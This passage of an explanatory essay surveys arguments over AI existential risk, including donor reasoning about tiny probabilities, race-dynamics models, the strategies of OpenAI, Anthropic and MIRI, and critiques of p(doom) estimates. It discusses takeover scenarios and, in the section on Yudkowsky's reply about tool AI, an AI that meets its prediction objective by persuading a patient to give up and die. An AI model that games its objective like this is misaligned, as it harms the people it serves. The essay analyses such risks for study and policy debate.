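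A donor might expect gifts to save no lives on average, with a standard deviation of one life per $5,000, and think the error in Salamon's estimate is as large as the estimate itself. For that donor, the formula lowers Salamon's estimate from eight lives per dollar to one life per $200 million.

Much of that drop comes from using a bell curve, under which a charity 40,000 standard deviations better than average is practically impossible. Karnofsky noted that the method also works on logarithms, which suit quantities that differ by large factors. If a typical gift saves one life per $5,000, give or take a factor of 10, and Salamon's figure is uncertain by a factor of 100, the middle of the adjusted range is about one life per $600. This version still reduces her claim enormously, but it makes the institute an excellent place to give rather than a terrible one.

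Karnofsky admitted that priors are hard to justify, and he trusted the intuitions behind his method more than the method itself. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, treats each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score. It gives no reason for choosing ten, and Karnofsky recalled that its rankings changed dramatically after it lowered the number. For a charity, even the right average is unknown, since it could be the average for other health charities, all charities or all attempts to do good.

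Experience with ordinary charities supports those intuitions. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer said that $200 could save a life, but within two years that figure proved far too low. GiveWell found major problems when it checked one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid, as described in its *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. These estimates were for treatments that doctors had already given to patients, so an estimate for preventing something that has never happened presumably deserves a larger correction.

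The philosophy blog post *Error adjusted expected value* (2011) applies the idea to the odds of disaster as well. It describes a long-held suspicion of treating a rough guess that some future technology will destroy the world like a well-established chance of an asteroid strike. Karnofsky's own formula was about the value of giving. He could take the danger seriously and still decline to fund the people working on it. In 2010 he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but he didn't think the Singularity Institute was a good place for a donor's money.

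### Whether a risk of several percent is Pascalian

Many people who worry about AI reply that the mugging doesn't apply to them because the odds they give are not tiny. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks, and proposes that risks at least that likely should not be called muggings. Freitas-Groff makes the same point about his own estimates, which ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Hubinger's 10% is even further from the tiny odds of a mugging. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares it to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

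This answers the worry about the size of the risk, but a donor also has to consider the chance that a particular gift changes the outcome, which may be tiny even if the risk is 10%. The philosopher Nick Beckstead defended such gifts in the comments under GiveWell's 2010 post. He wrote that a single vote in some swing states has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and nobody considers voting a case of Pascal's mugging. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives, so even a 1 in 10 million chance of doing that would save seven expected lives. *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* (Wiblin, 2012) makes a similar comparison. Beckstead conceded that his comparison was imperfect, because a voter can count on millions of others to turn out, while few people were working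 on existential risk.

Karnofsky replied that small probabilities didn't bother him. He would pay to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figure. By a mugging he meant a case where his only sense of the probability was that it seemed very low. Beckstead answered that people can often set a lower limit without knowing the exact odds. For example, he had no idea how likely copper was to do really well over thirty years, but would say at least 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky still wasn't comfortable putting the institute's chance of success above any threshold. Copper has a long price history, and past elections give some basis for estimating the power of a vote, but there is no comparable record of donations preventing extinction.

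The journalist Dylan Matthews similarly complained that nobody could tell whether donations to AI safety had a 10⁻¹⁵ or a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of success. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* accuses him of confusing deep uncertainty with deep scepticism, and argues that someone who is really uncertain should guess closer to 50%. That may be reasonable for a simple yes-or-no claim, but it is much less reasonable for a plan that needs many things to go right. Few people would give the goofog institute even odds just because they knew nothing about it.

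Even the reply about the size of the risk depends on the stated odds being sound. Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear "10%" from a senior scientist at Anthropic will take it as an expert estimate, although nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. If the 10% only expresses a feeling, it is weak evidence that the risk is far above one in a million.

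The argument doesn't need the 10% estimate to be accurate, because it would have to be 100,000 times too high before the true risk fell to one in a million. Even the median superforecaster's 0.38% is 3,800 times higher than that. But changing the question's format moved college graduates' answers by nearly six orders of magnitude, more than enough to take a 10% estimate below one in a million. A few people also reach odds that low by argument. One participant in an online debate started with the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction per decade. He then cut this to 1 in 10 million on the grounds that humans are unusually resilient. At his odds, AI risk might really be a Pascalian case, though none of the mammal species behind his starting figure was building machines smarter than itself.

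### The charge of diverting effort from present harms

Carrico ended his parody with a list of what the billion dollars could do instead: treat neglected diseases in poor countries, build renewable energy, strengthen international law or help provide a basic income. Robert Daoust, a commenter on GiveWell's 2010 post, was also suspicious of attention to future suffering when people were neglecting so much present suffering. The writer Cory Doctorow makes the same charge in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), calling worry about AI becoming intelligent "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy".

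The usual response is that a society can pay for both. Spending Jones's 1.8% of national income would leave more than 98% for everything else. By January 2014, according to Karnofsky, half of GiveWell's short preliminary investigations of possible causes were about global catastrophic risks, and GiveWell went on recommending health charities. Talk of extinction also did not create or replace the public's unease about AI. Axios reports that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centers long before most of them heard about p(doom).

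An individual donor, however, can spend each dollar only once. At GiveWell's estimate of $5,000 per death prevented, a billion dollars given to the goofog institute could have saved 200,000 people. The 1 in 1,250 threshold already accounts for those lives. The charge of diverting money from the poor is therefore strong against projects with little chance of working, but weak if the money would never have gone to the poor. Diverted attention is harder to measure. Gowers writes that until recently his "anxiety of choice" was climate change, which implies that a person has room for only one such worry.

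Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the real dispute is about framing, not probabilities, because the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. More funding would not settle this complaint, since a government could pay generously for both malaria nets and AI safety and still let the companies decide which dangers it discusses. Some measures don't force a choice between present and future dangers. The treaties on automated weapons and malicious software that Carrico wanted in 2007 would protect people from today's armies and criminals, and would also leave fewer weapons within reach of a hostile machine.

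## Deciding whether to build a friendly system first

Someone who believes that superintelligence will probably kill everybody could campaign for a ban, or do nothing because nothing would help. To justify building one instead, the Singularitarians needed three more claims: that the first superintelligence will determine the outcome, that people can design one to be friendly, and that a careful group can finish first.

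### From Yudkowsky to Bostrom

In 1996 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, wrote an online essay about what happens when computers do the research on faster computers. Goertzel (2015) quotes its opening in *Superintelligence*, a long review of Nick Bostrom's book of the same name. In the essay's scenario, AIs that match human speed take two years to double their speed, then one year to double it again, then six months, so the series ends within four years. The essay's numbers pointed to 2021. A project with a one-year lead would finish while its closest rival's machines were only four times as fast as people. If progress runs like that, whoever is ahead at the start decides the outcome.

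Goertzel interacted with Yudkowsky in those years, mostly online, and got the feeling that Yudkowsky hoped to solve the problem of friendliness himself, well before anyone else built an unfriendly system. Supporters of the Singularity Institute seemed to expect a breakthrough any day, and Goertzel often heard that Yudkowsky might be the only person alive smart enough to achieve it. But Yudkowsky became increasingly impressed by how hard the problem was.

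Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the academic version of the argument. Bostrom thought that the faster machines improved themselves, the more likely a single project was to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take over the world. He also argued that it would be better for superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, because a friendly superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not protect them from a superintelligence.

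But he wanted projects to cooperate, and he did not tell careful people to rush. He thought a superintelligence should serve all of humanity. Goertzel reads the book as favoring heavy regulation, perhaps with only a few government-approved researchers allowed to do the work. He found nearly all its core ideas stated more bluntly in Yudkowsky's writing, including the idea that it might be best for a small elite to develop advanced AI in secret.

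### When joining the race helps

A simple test with invented numbers shows what the three claims contribute. Suppose that somebody will build a superintelligence in any case and that the first one settles the outcome. The existing rivals have a chance *f* of making it friendly. A careful newcomer has a better chance, *g*, and wins the race with probability *w*. But a new competitor makes everyone hurry, which lowers every project's chance of success by *d*. If the newcomer stays out, the chance of a friendly outcome is *f*. If it enters, the chance is

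w(g − d) + (1 − w)(f − d) = f + w(g − f) − d

so entering helps only if w(g − f) is larger than d.

If f = 0.30, g = 0.50 and w = 0.25, the newcomer is 20 percentage points more likely than its rivals to build a friendly system, but it wins only a quarter of the time. Its extra care therefore adds 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, or 5 points, to the chance of a friendly outcome. If its entry also lowers everyone's chance of building a friendly system by 6 points, the overall chance falls from 30% to 29%, even though the newcomer is safer than its rivals.

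| Rivals succeed (f) | Newcomer succeeds (g) | Newcomer wins (w) | Cost of entry (d) | Friendly outcome without and with the newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 25% | 6 points | 30%, 29% |
| 30% | 50% | 25% | 4 points | 30%, 31% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 6 points | 30%, 34% |
| 80% | 100% | 25% | 6 points | 80%, 79% |
| 98% | 100% | 25% | 1 point | 98%, 97.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 25% | 1 point | 30%, 29% |

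Without the newcomer, the risk of disaster is 70% in the top row and 20% in the fourth, yet entering does one point of harm in both. A high risk leaves more room for improvement but doesn't guarantee any. When rivals already succeed 98% of the time, even a perfect newcomer with a 25% chance of winning can add at most half a point. Whether a newcomer improves the odds depends on the other claims. The benefit disappears if careful groups never win, or if nobody can design friendliness in, since g is then no higher than f. Winning also matters less than the formula assumes if a later machine could still correct the first one's mistakes.

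The people who estimate g are usually the founders. Suppose they believe it is 50% when it is really 40%, and entering the race itself lowers humanity's chances by 4 percentage points. They expect to raise those chances by 1 point overall, but they actually lower them by 1.5. If ten groups estimate g and only the most optimistic one enters, that group has probably overestimated it.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

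Ben Goertzel objected to the belief that f is tiny, or in other words that anyone building AGI without a proven design is about to kill the human race. The institute had helped fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build AGI, and had for a while given him the title of director of research. When he blogged about his current work in 2010, many supporters of the institute commented that they hoped he would fail. One told him that going ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust".

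Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, could not find a clear argument for this belief, so he put one together. He thought it fairly plausible that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be unfriendly. But he doubted that human values are so fragile that a machine with roughly human values would soon turn on people, and he expected runaway self-improvement only after a machine had very obviously reached human level. He also wrote that pointing out a scary possibility is very different from showing that it is likely.

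He also doubted that the institute could deliver a high g. In the version on the IEET site, he explains that a proof of safety holds only under assumptions about physics, which physicists keep revising. He adds that nobody can define "friendly" precisely enough to prove anything about it. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe but would need far too much computing power to run. He suspected that any efficient intelligence has to be somewhat unpredictable.

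His alternative was to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics along with their abilities. Humanity could then decide together whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch for dangers. He admitted that nasty people might misuse the early systems or rush to build something worse. But he proposed the slogan "You don't have to kill my grandma to avoid the Holocaust!" to argue that delay also kills people, because people die every day of diseases that advanced AI might cure.

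On LessWrong, one reader defended Goertzel's tentative hope that great intelligence brings empathy. The reader argued that a machine without empathy would miss out on endless profitable cooperation with people. Someone asked how much empathy the reader had for an *E. coli* bacterium, and the answer was "zero". Another commenter pointed out that asking a slow human and waiting for a reply might take a superintelligence more effort than doing the job itself.

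Events have mostly followed Goertzel's path. AI companies built early systems, experimented on them, and learned things that nobody had worked out from theory, such as which kinds of moral training carry over to new situations. But humanity has not made the collective decision that he wanted next. The institute was the main advocate of building a friendly system first, but it was not building any system in 2010, because anyone who believed the Scary Idea had to find a safe design before writing any code.

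### Karnofsky on the careful group

Karnofsky thought the careful group was itself a danger. In his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, he imagined that its researchers had finished a friendly AI, considered their argument for its safety airtight, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if they switched it on. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one would risk the world on an untested theory. He quoted Wei Dai's LessWrong comment that cryptographers with decades of practice still publish security proofs that contain mistakes or prove the wrong thing.

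In the entry test, this puts g below 0.10. If f is 0.30 and w is 0.25, the newcomer lowers the chance of a friendly outcome by at least 5 percentage points, even if its rivals don't hurry.

Karnofsky expected ordinary programmers to do better because they make tools. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, but doesn't drive the car. An agent works out the best action and then takes it. He thought nearly all software, including a very intelligent program, could run as a tool, and that the institute was promoting the more dangerous design. He was also over 90% confident that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would come to seem meaningless or unimportant. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered.

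Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered that a powerful tool would need the same specialists to make it safe. He borrowed a commenter's example of an AI scored on the accuracy of its predictions. A patient asks it for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that death is certain and near, and the patient gives up and dies. The prediction was correct, and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky also argued that people might be unable to check even honest advice. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they could not verify for themselves that the protein would fold as promised. He added that much software already acts without waiting for human approval, from factory robots to programs that trade shares within microseconds.

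Yudkowsky better predicted where the industry would go. AI companies turned chatbots that only answered questions into agents, because customers want the work done for them. Karnofsky was right that experiments would matter more than a finished theory. No company has a finished theory of friendliness, and companies developed their methods for making models behave through trials on working systems.

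Some supporters also told Karnofsky that people would build agents to gain power and outrun other teams. He replied that anyone so reckless would not slow down to apply a theory of friendliness, so the right remedy was security measures to stop people from launching such machines.

### Policing instead of building

Carrico had proposed a similar remedy in 2007, calling for international agreements on automated weapons and malicious software. His approach has an advantage over the build-first plan because it doesn't require knowing how to make a superintelligence friendly or when one might arrive.

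Yudkowsky's objection that a ban would only leave the work to rogue states and fringe groups is weaker now than in 2001. The leading systems of 2026 need huge data centers that are hard to hide and specialized chips that only a handful of manufacturers make, though better software could still reduce the hardware needed. Carrico's proposal, however, is aimed mostly at armies and criminals, and an agreement on automated weapons would have done little to restrain a company that sells chatbots.

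Most people in the debate assumed that nobody would stop developing the technology. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) disagreed even about how to reason about the world, but their opening list of shared beliefs includes the claim that humans are unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily. If that is true, policing can at best delay a superintelligent machine, and it matters a great deal who builds it.

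### How a race wears away safety

The entry test treats d as a guess. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that can be used to estimate it. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's level of safety.

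A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the cut brings a gain of εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/n, so it costs ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, at

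s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 each settle at s = 1/2, so the race ends in disaster half the time.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

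| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and adding teams usually increases it. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. The danger also falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more than haste. If μ is large enough and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner will probably be a strong team with no need to take risks. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3%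 with two teams and 1.3% with five.

The model is discouraging for a careful newcomer. When a third team joins two bitter rivals and no team knows its own or the others' capability, everyone's safety falls from 1/2 to 1/3, a drop (d) of about 0.17. With a one-in-three chance of winning, the newcomer would have to start 50 points better than its rivals to break even. Since they start at 50%, it would have to start at 100%.

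If one of two teams insisted on complete safety and the other kept its safety level at 1/2, the careful team would win one race in eight. The chance of a safe outcome would still rise from 50% to 56%, provided that the rival did not respond. But a team with e = 1 would never choose this, because the other team would win most of the time.

In the model, any team can make its AI completely safe by working slowly enough. This favors the build-first argument because it assumes that people know how to make an AI friendly and only need the patience to do it. If Karnofsky was right about the careful group's chances, every figure in the table is too low.

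### When rivals can stop

Every team in that model races to the end, but a real company or country can stop. Economists have tried to work out when one would.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the players race however large the possible catastrophe is. A larger possible loss normally makes waiting more attractive. But if a rival's machine would kill everyone just as surely as one's own, holding back offers little protection, so the players race for fear of coming second.

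Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed, and either can stop for good at any time. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk at each moment of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk is over and they keep earning money from what they have built. A firm wants to continue as long as the next step would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the risk it adds. Beyond that point, each would rather stop if the other stops too. If both can see instantly whether the other has stopped, neither goes further, because whoever stops first knows the other will follow.

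The result depends on good monitoring and trust. If each firm is too slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each firm thinks the other is likely to be a "crazy type" that never stops. At middling levels of trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster occurs, and slightly better monitoring can make things worse because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

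Armstrong and colleagues found that information was dangerous when it showed teams how strong their rivals were. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has stopped, which is helpful. Inspectors could provide this benefit without the danger by checking whether a company is running a large training job, without disclosing how good its models are.

Company leaders have described nearly this situation. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Hassabis said "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

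The entry test also changes if it is possible that nobody builds. Suppose humanity's chance of a good future is 30% without a worldwide halt and 90% with one, after allowing for other dangers and for the benefits of AI that people would miss. A halt would then add 60 points. Suppose also that a careful group could add 5 points by entering the race without making anyone hurry. The group would do more good by campaigning for a halt if it could raise the chance of one by more than 5/60, or about 8 points. If its entry would instead lower the chance of a good future by 6 points, as in the first example, any harmless campaign would be better than entering.

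Someone who values a future without superintelligence at only 50% would need a campaign that raised the chance of a halt by 25 points, which would be hard for one organization to achieve. A temporary pause could also be worthwhile. If researchers used it to raise everyone's chance of success from 30% to 40%, the pause would achieve twice as much as the careful group could by joining the race without causing harm.

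### OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." The email, which became public through a later lawsuit, contains most of the build-first argument, with Google as the careless rival. OpenAI was more tactful in its public announcement that December, saying it wanted a leading research institution to exist that would put a good outcome for all ahead of its own self-interest.

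OpenAI also saw that its own presence could make the race worse. Its 2018 charter promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Many forecasts now put AGI about that close, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing.

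In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, who had warned about the race to build AGI, had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman was right, the build-first argument increased the number of competitors before its original advocates had built anything.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, reasons in much the same way. Its constitution for Claude (2026) calls the company's position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. *Core Views on AI Safety* (Anthropic, 2023) adds that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers need such systems to study. Goertzel had also argued for experiments in 2010, but he did so because he did not believe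 the Scary Idea, much of which Anthropic takes seriously.

This second reason doesn't depend on winning. If a newcomer's published research raises every project's chance of success, the entry test should count that gain too. In the original example, a gain of 2 percentage points for everyone would change the newcomer's net effect from one point of harm to one point of good. The bet still depends on the assumption that powerful AI is coming regardless, and a company that builds it helps make that assumption true.

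Karnofsky now works at Anthropic too, where, according to Clearer Thinking, he works on the design of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling the risks of increasingly capable models. This doesn't necessarily mean he has changed his mind about the institute's old plan. He had objected that it would stake everything on an untested theory, whereas Anthropic at least tests its models before releasing them.

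### MIRI turns against the plan

MIRI, which set out to create Friendly AI, now opposes every attempt to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs in *Time* magazine in March 2023. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published that January, MIRI put policy work and public communication ahead of its technical research, which it thought extremely unlikely to succeed in time. That year it also sought to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose warning applies even to builders with the best intentions.

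MIRI still believes that superintelligence will come unless somebody prevents it, that it will be unfriendly by default, and that the first one will settle the outcome. But it no longer believes anybody can design a friendly one with present methods. On that view, f and g in the entry test are both close to zero, so a careful company is no better than a careless one, and its entry can only speed up the race. Yudkowsky once treated a high risk as a reason to build first, but his p(doom) of over 95% is now a reason not to build.

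MIRI also had to abandon its old assumption that people would not stop developing AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), written by MIRI researchers, proposes limiting the scale of AI training and checking where the chips are. The agreement would also restrict some research, which partly addresses Yudkowsky's old worry that better software would let small groups build superintelligence in secret.

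The companies and MIRI therefore disagree mainly about g. Anthropic's success in teaching models some good conduct suggests that g isn't zero for present systems, but nobody knows whether the methods will work on a superintelligence. Someone who puts g at only 20%, and thinks the other companies have no chance, could still want a careful company in the race if a halt seemed hopeless.

### Coxon's resignation and the proposed ban

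Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years working at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data. In his resignation posts, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. This is one former employee's account, though it closely matches Anthropic's own description of its bet.

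Coxon objected most to who was making the bet, which he called a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack". Carrico had asked in 2007 who would own the machine, and Coxon raised the question again after helping to build its possible precursors. He was optimistic about coordination, and thought warnings like the Hugging Face incident had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on the pace of development. But he thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models.

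The posts reached 100 million people within two days, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Hubinger, who backed the warning, also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet. The company had also dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan to keep building. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites an Amodei essay from that month titled "We must pace the frontier".

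Leaving a race does not always undo the harm of joining it, so Amodei's position may be consistent even though it looks contradictory. In the original example, the careful company's entry lowered the chance of a friendly outcome from 30% to 29%. If the company then quits, the chance returns to 30% if its rivals slow down again, but falls to 24% if they keep up the faster pace. So a person could wish that nobody had founded Anthropic and still want it to stay in the race until the others agree to stop.

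A law could make several companies stop at once. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026). Critics think the bill's definitions would cover systems that people already use. Congress has not passed the bill. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

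Legislators may also be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

An American law would not stop foreign companies. Suppose American companies have a 30% chance of making a superintelligence friendly, foreign ones have a 20% chance, and the Americans would win the race 80% of the time. The overall chance of a friendly outcome is then 28%. If only the Americans stop, it falls to 20%, unless the foreign companies become more careful once they are no longer racing the Americans. But if a worldwide halt is again as good as a 90% chance of a friendly outcome, the law is better than the race if it has more than about an 11% chance of persuading other countries to stop too.

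Supporters of racing think the chance is lower than that. They describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that these supporters overestimate the prize and that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their model may also apply to the United States and China. If it does, each government would need to believe beforehand that the other might stop, and to find out quickly whether it had.

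## Testing whether an estimate can be trusted

A company deciding whether to join a race, or a government deciding whether to halt one, needs real probabilities for its calculation, and critics say nobody has them. Carrico made this complaint about the movement's "5% risk" in 2007, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have since developed it into a full argument.

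### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by counting similar past cases, deriving the number from a model that people have good reason to trust, or pointing to a record of good forecasts. They think estimates of extinction from AI have none of this support.

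Counting past cases works for car accidents, where choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by only 20%. For AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as the past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether people can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it, which is what forecasters are most unsure about.

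A model can sometimes replace past cases. No asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. This works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical process. The risk from AI also depends on future inventions and on what governments do, and nobody has a tested model of either. Researchers are still working out what such a model should look like. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists open questions drawn from a review of five research traditions and a workshop with 22 experts.

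The remaining reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine somebody who has correctly predicted many elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe that prediction, because skill at predicting elections has nothing to do with aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters' successes on other questions are about as irrelevant to extinction by AI.

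They add that exaggerating tiny risks hardly worsens a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring. Suppose two forecasters answer different sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability. The second does the same unless it is below 1%, when she reports 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. For the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, they would have to answer about 100 million questions under one common scoring rule (the logarithmic score) and a trillion under another (the Brier score).

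The numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only 1% of questions, and by less than a percentage point on those. If the second forecaster's minimum probability is ε, the expected gap in logarithmic score is proportional to ε², while the random variation in each score stays about the same. The number of questions needed therefore grows as 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million when ε is 0.01.

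But much of that luck comes from giving the two forecasters different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical 99% of the time, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. A test of only rare events would need far fewer. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. Such a test can therefore catch a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks in general, but it can't show whether someone who judges 300 other rare risks well would also judge this one well.

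Narayanan and Kapoor also think the scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite penalty. Someone who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 10% or one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting 5%. That looks inflated if the right figure is one in a million, but 5% is also the probability to bet on for someone who can't tell which of the two is right.

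### What the objection rules out

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such forecasts. They don't object to them as research, or claim that nobody can give a unique event a probability. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's strong feeling isn't one. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden companies and users now because of a speculative danger later.

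They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that a policy raises it. This is a good objection, since their claim also has no reference class or tested model behind it. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked whether the policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

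Another reader raised a problem that better data wouldn't solve. Scientists can estimate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody would try to deflect it, or the effects of carbon emissions as if nobody would try to cut them. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies will do some work on control whatever happens, since a system that does what its user wants is a better product.

### Waiting to see

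The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped organize the 2022 tournament, spent decades making forecasters accountable. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) describes Tetlock's method as tying the forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford points out that waiting is not a fully satisfactory way to test a forecast of human extinction.

Extinction forecasts can be checked only if humanity survives, and even then the result would be weak evidence about which forecast was right. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If everyone is still alive in 2036, the first had given that result a 90% chance and the second 99%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Someone who began with no preference between them would now think the second forecaster 52% likely to be the one with the right number.

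Harford retells a story about King Louis XI of France, whose astrologer correctly predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week. The king decided to have the astrologer killed, but first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer said he would die three days before the king. Louis could have tested this prediction by killing him, but only at the risk of his own life. People who say that a superintelligence would kill everyone have also made a prediction that is too dangerous to test, though they might be sincere.

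Harford doubts that even an accurate number would help much. Planners at a maker of mainframe computers once forecast the world's demand for computing power, but did not think seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast would have been useless to a company that sold mainframes. A government with a correct p(doom) of 6% would likewise not know whether to guard against a plague, a war between drone fleets or a machine with its own plans.

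### A review of famous AI predictions

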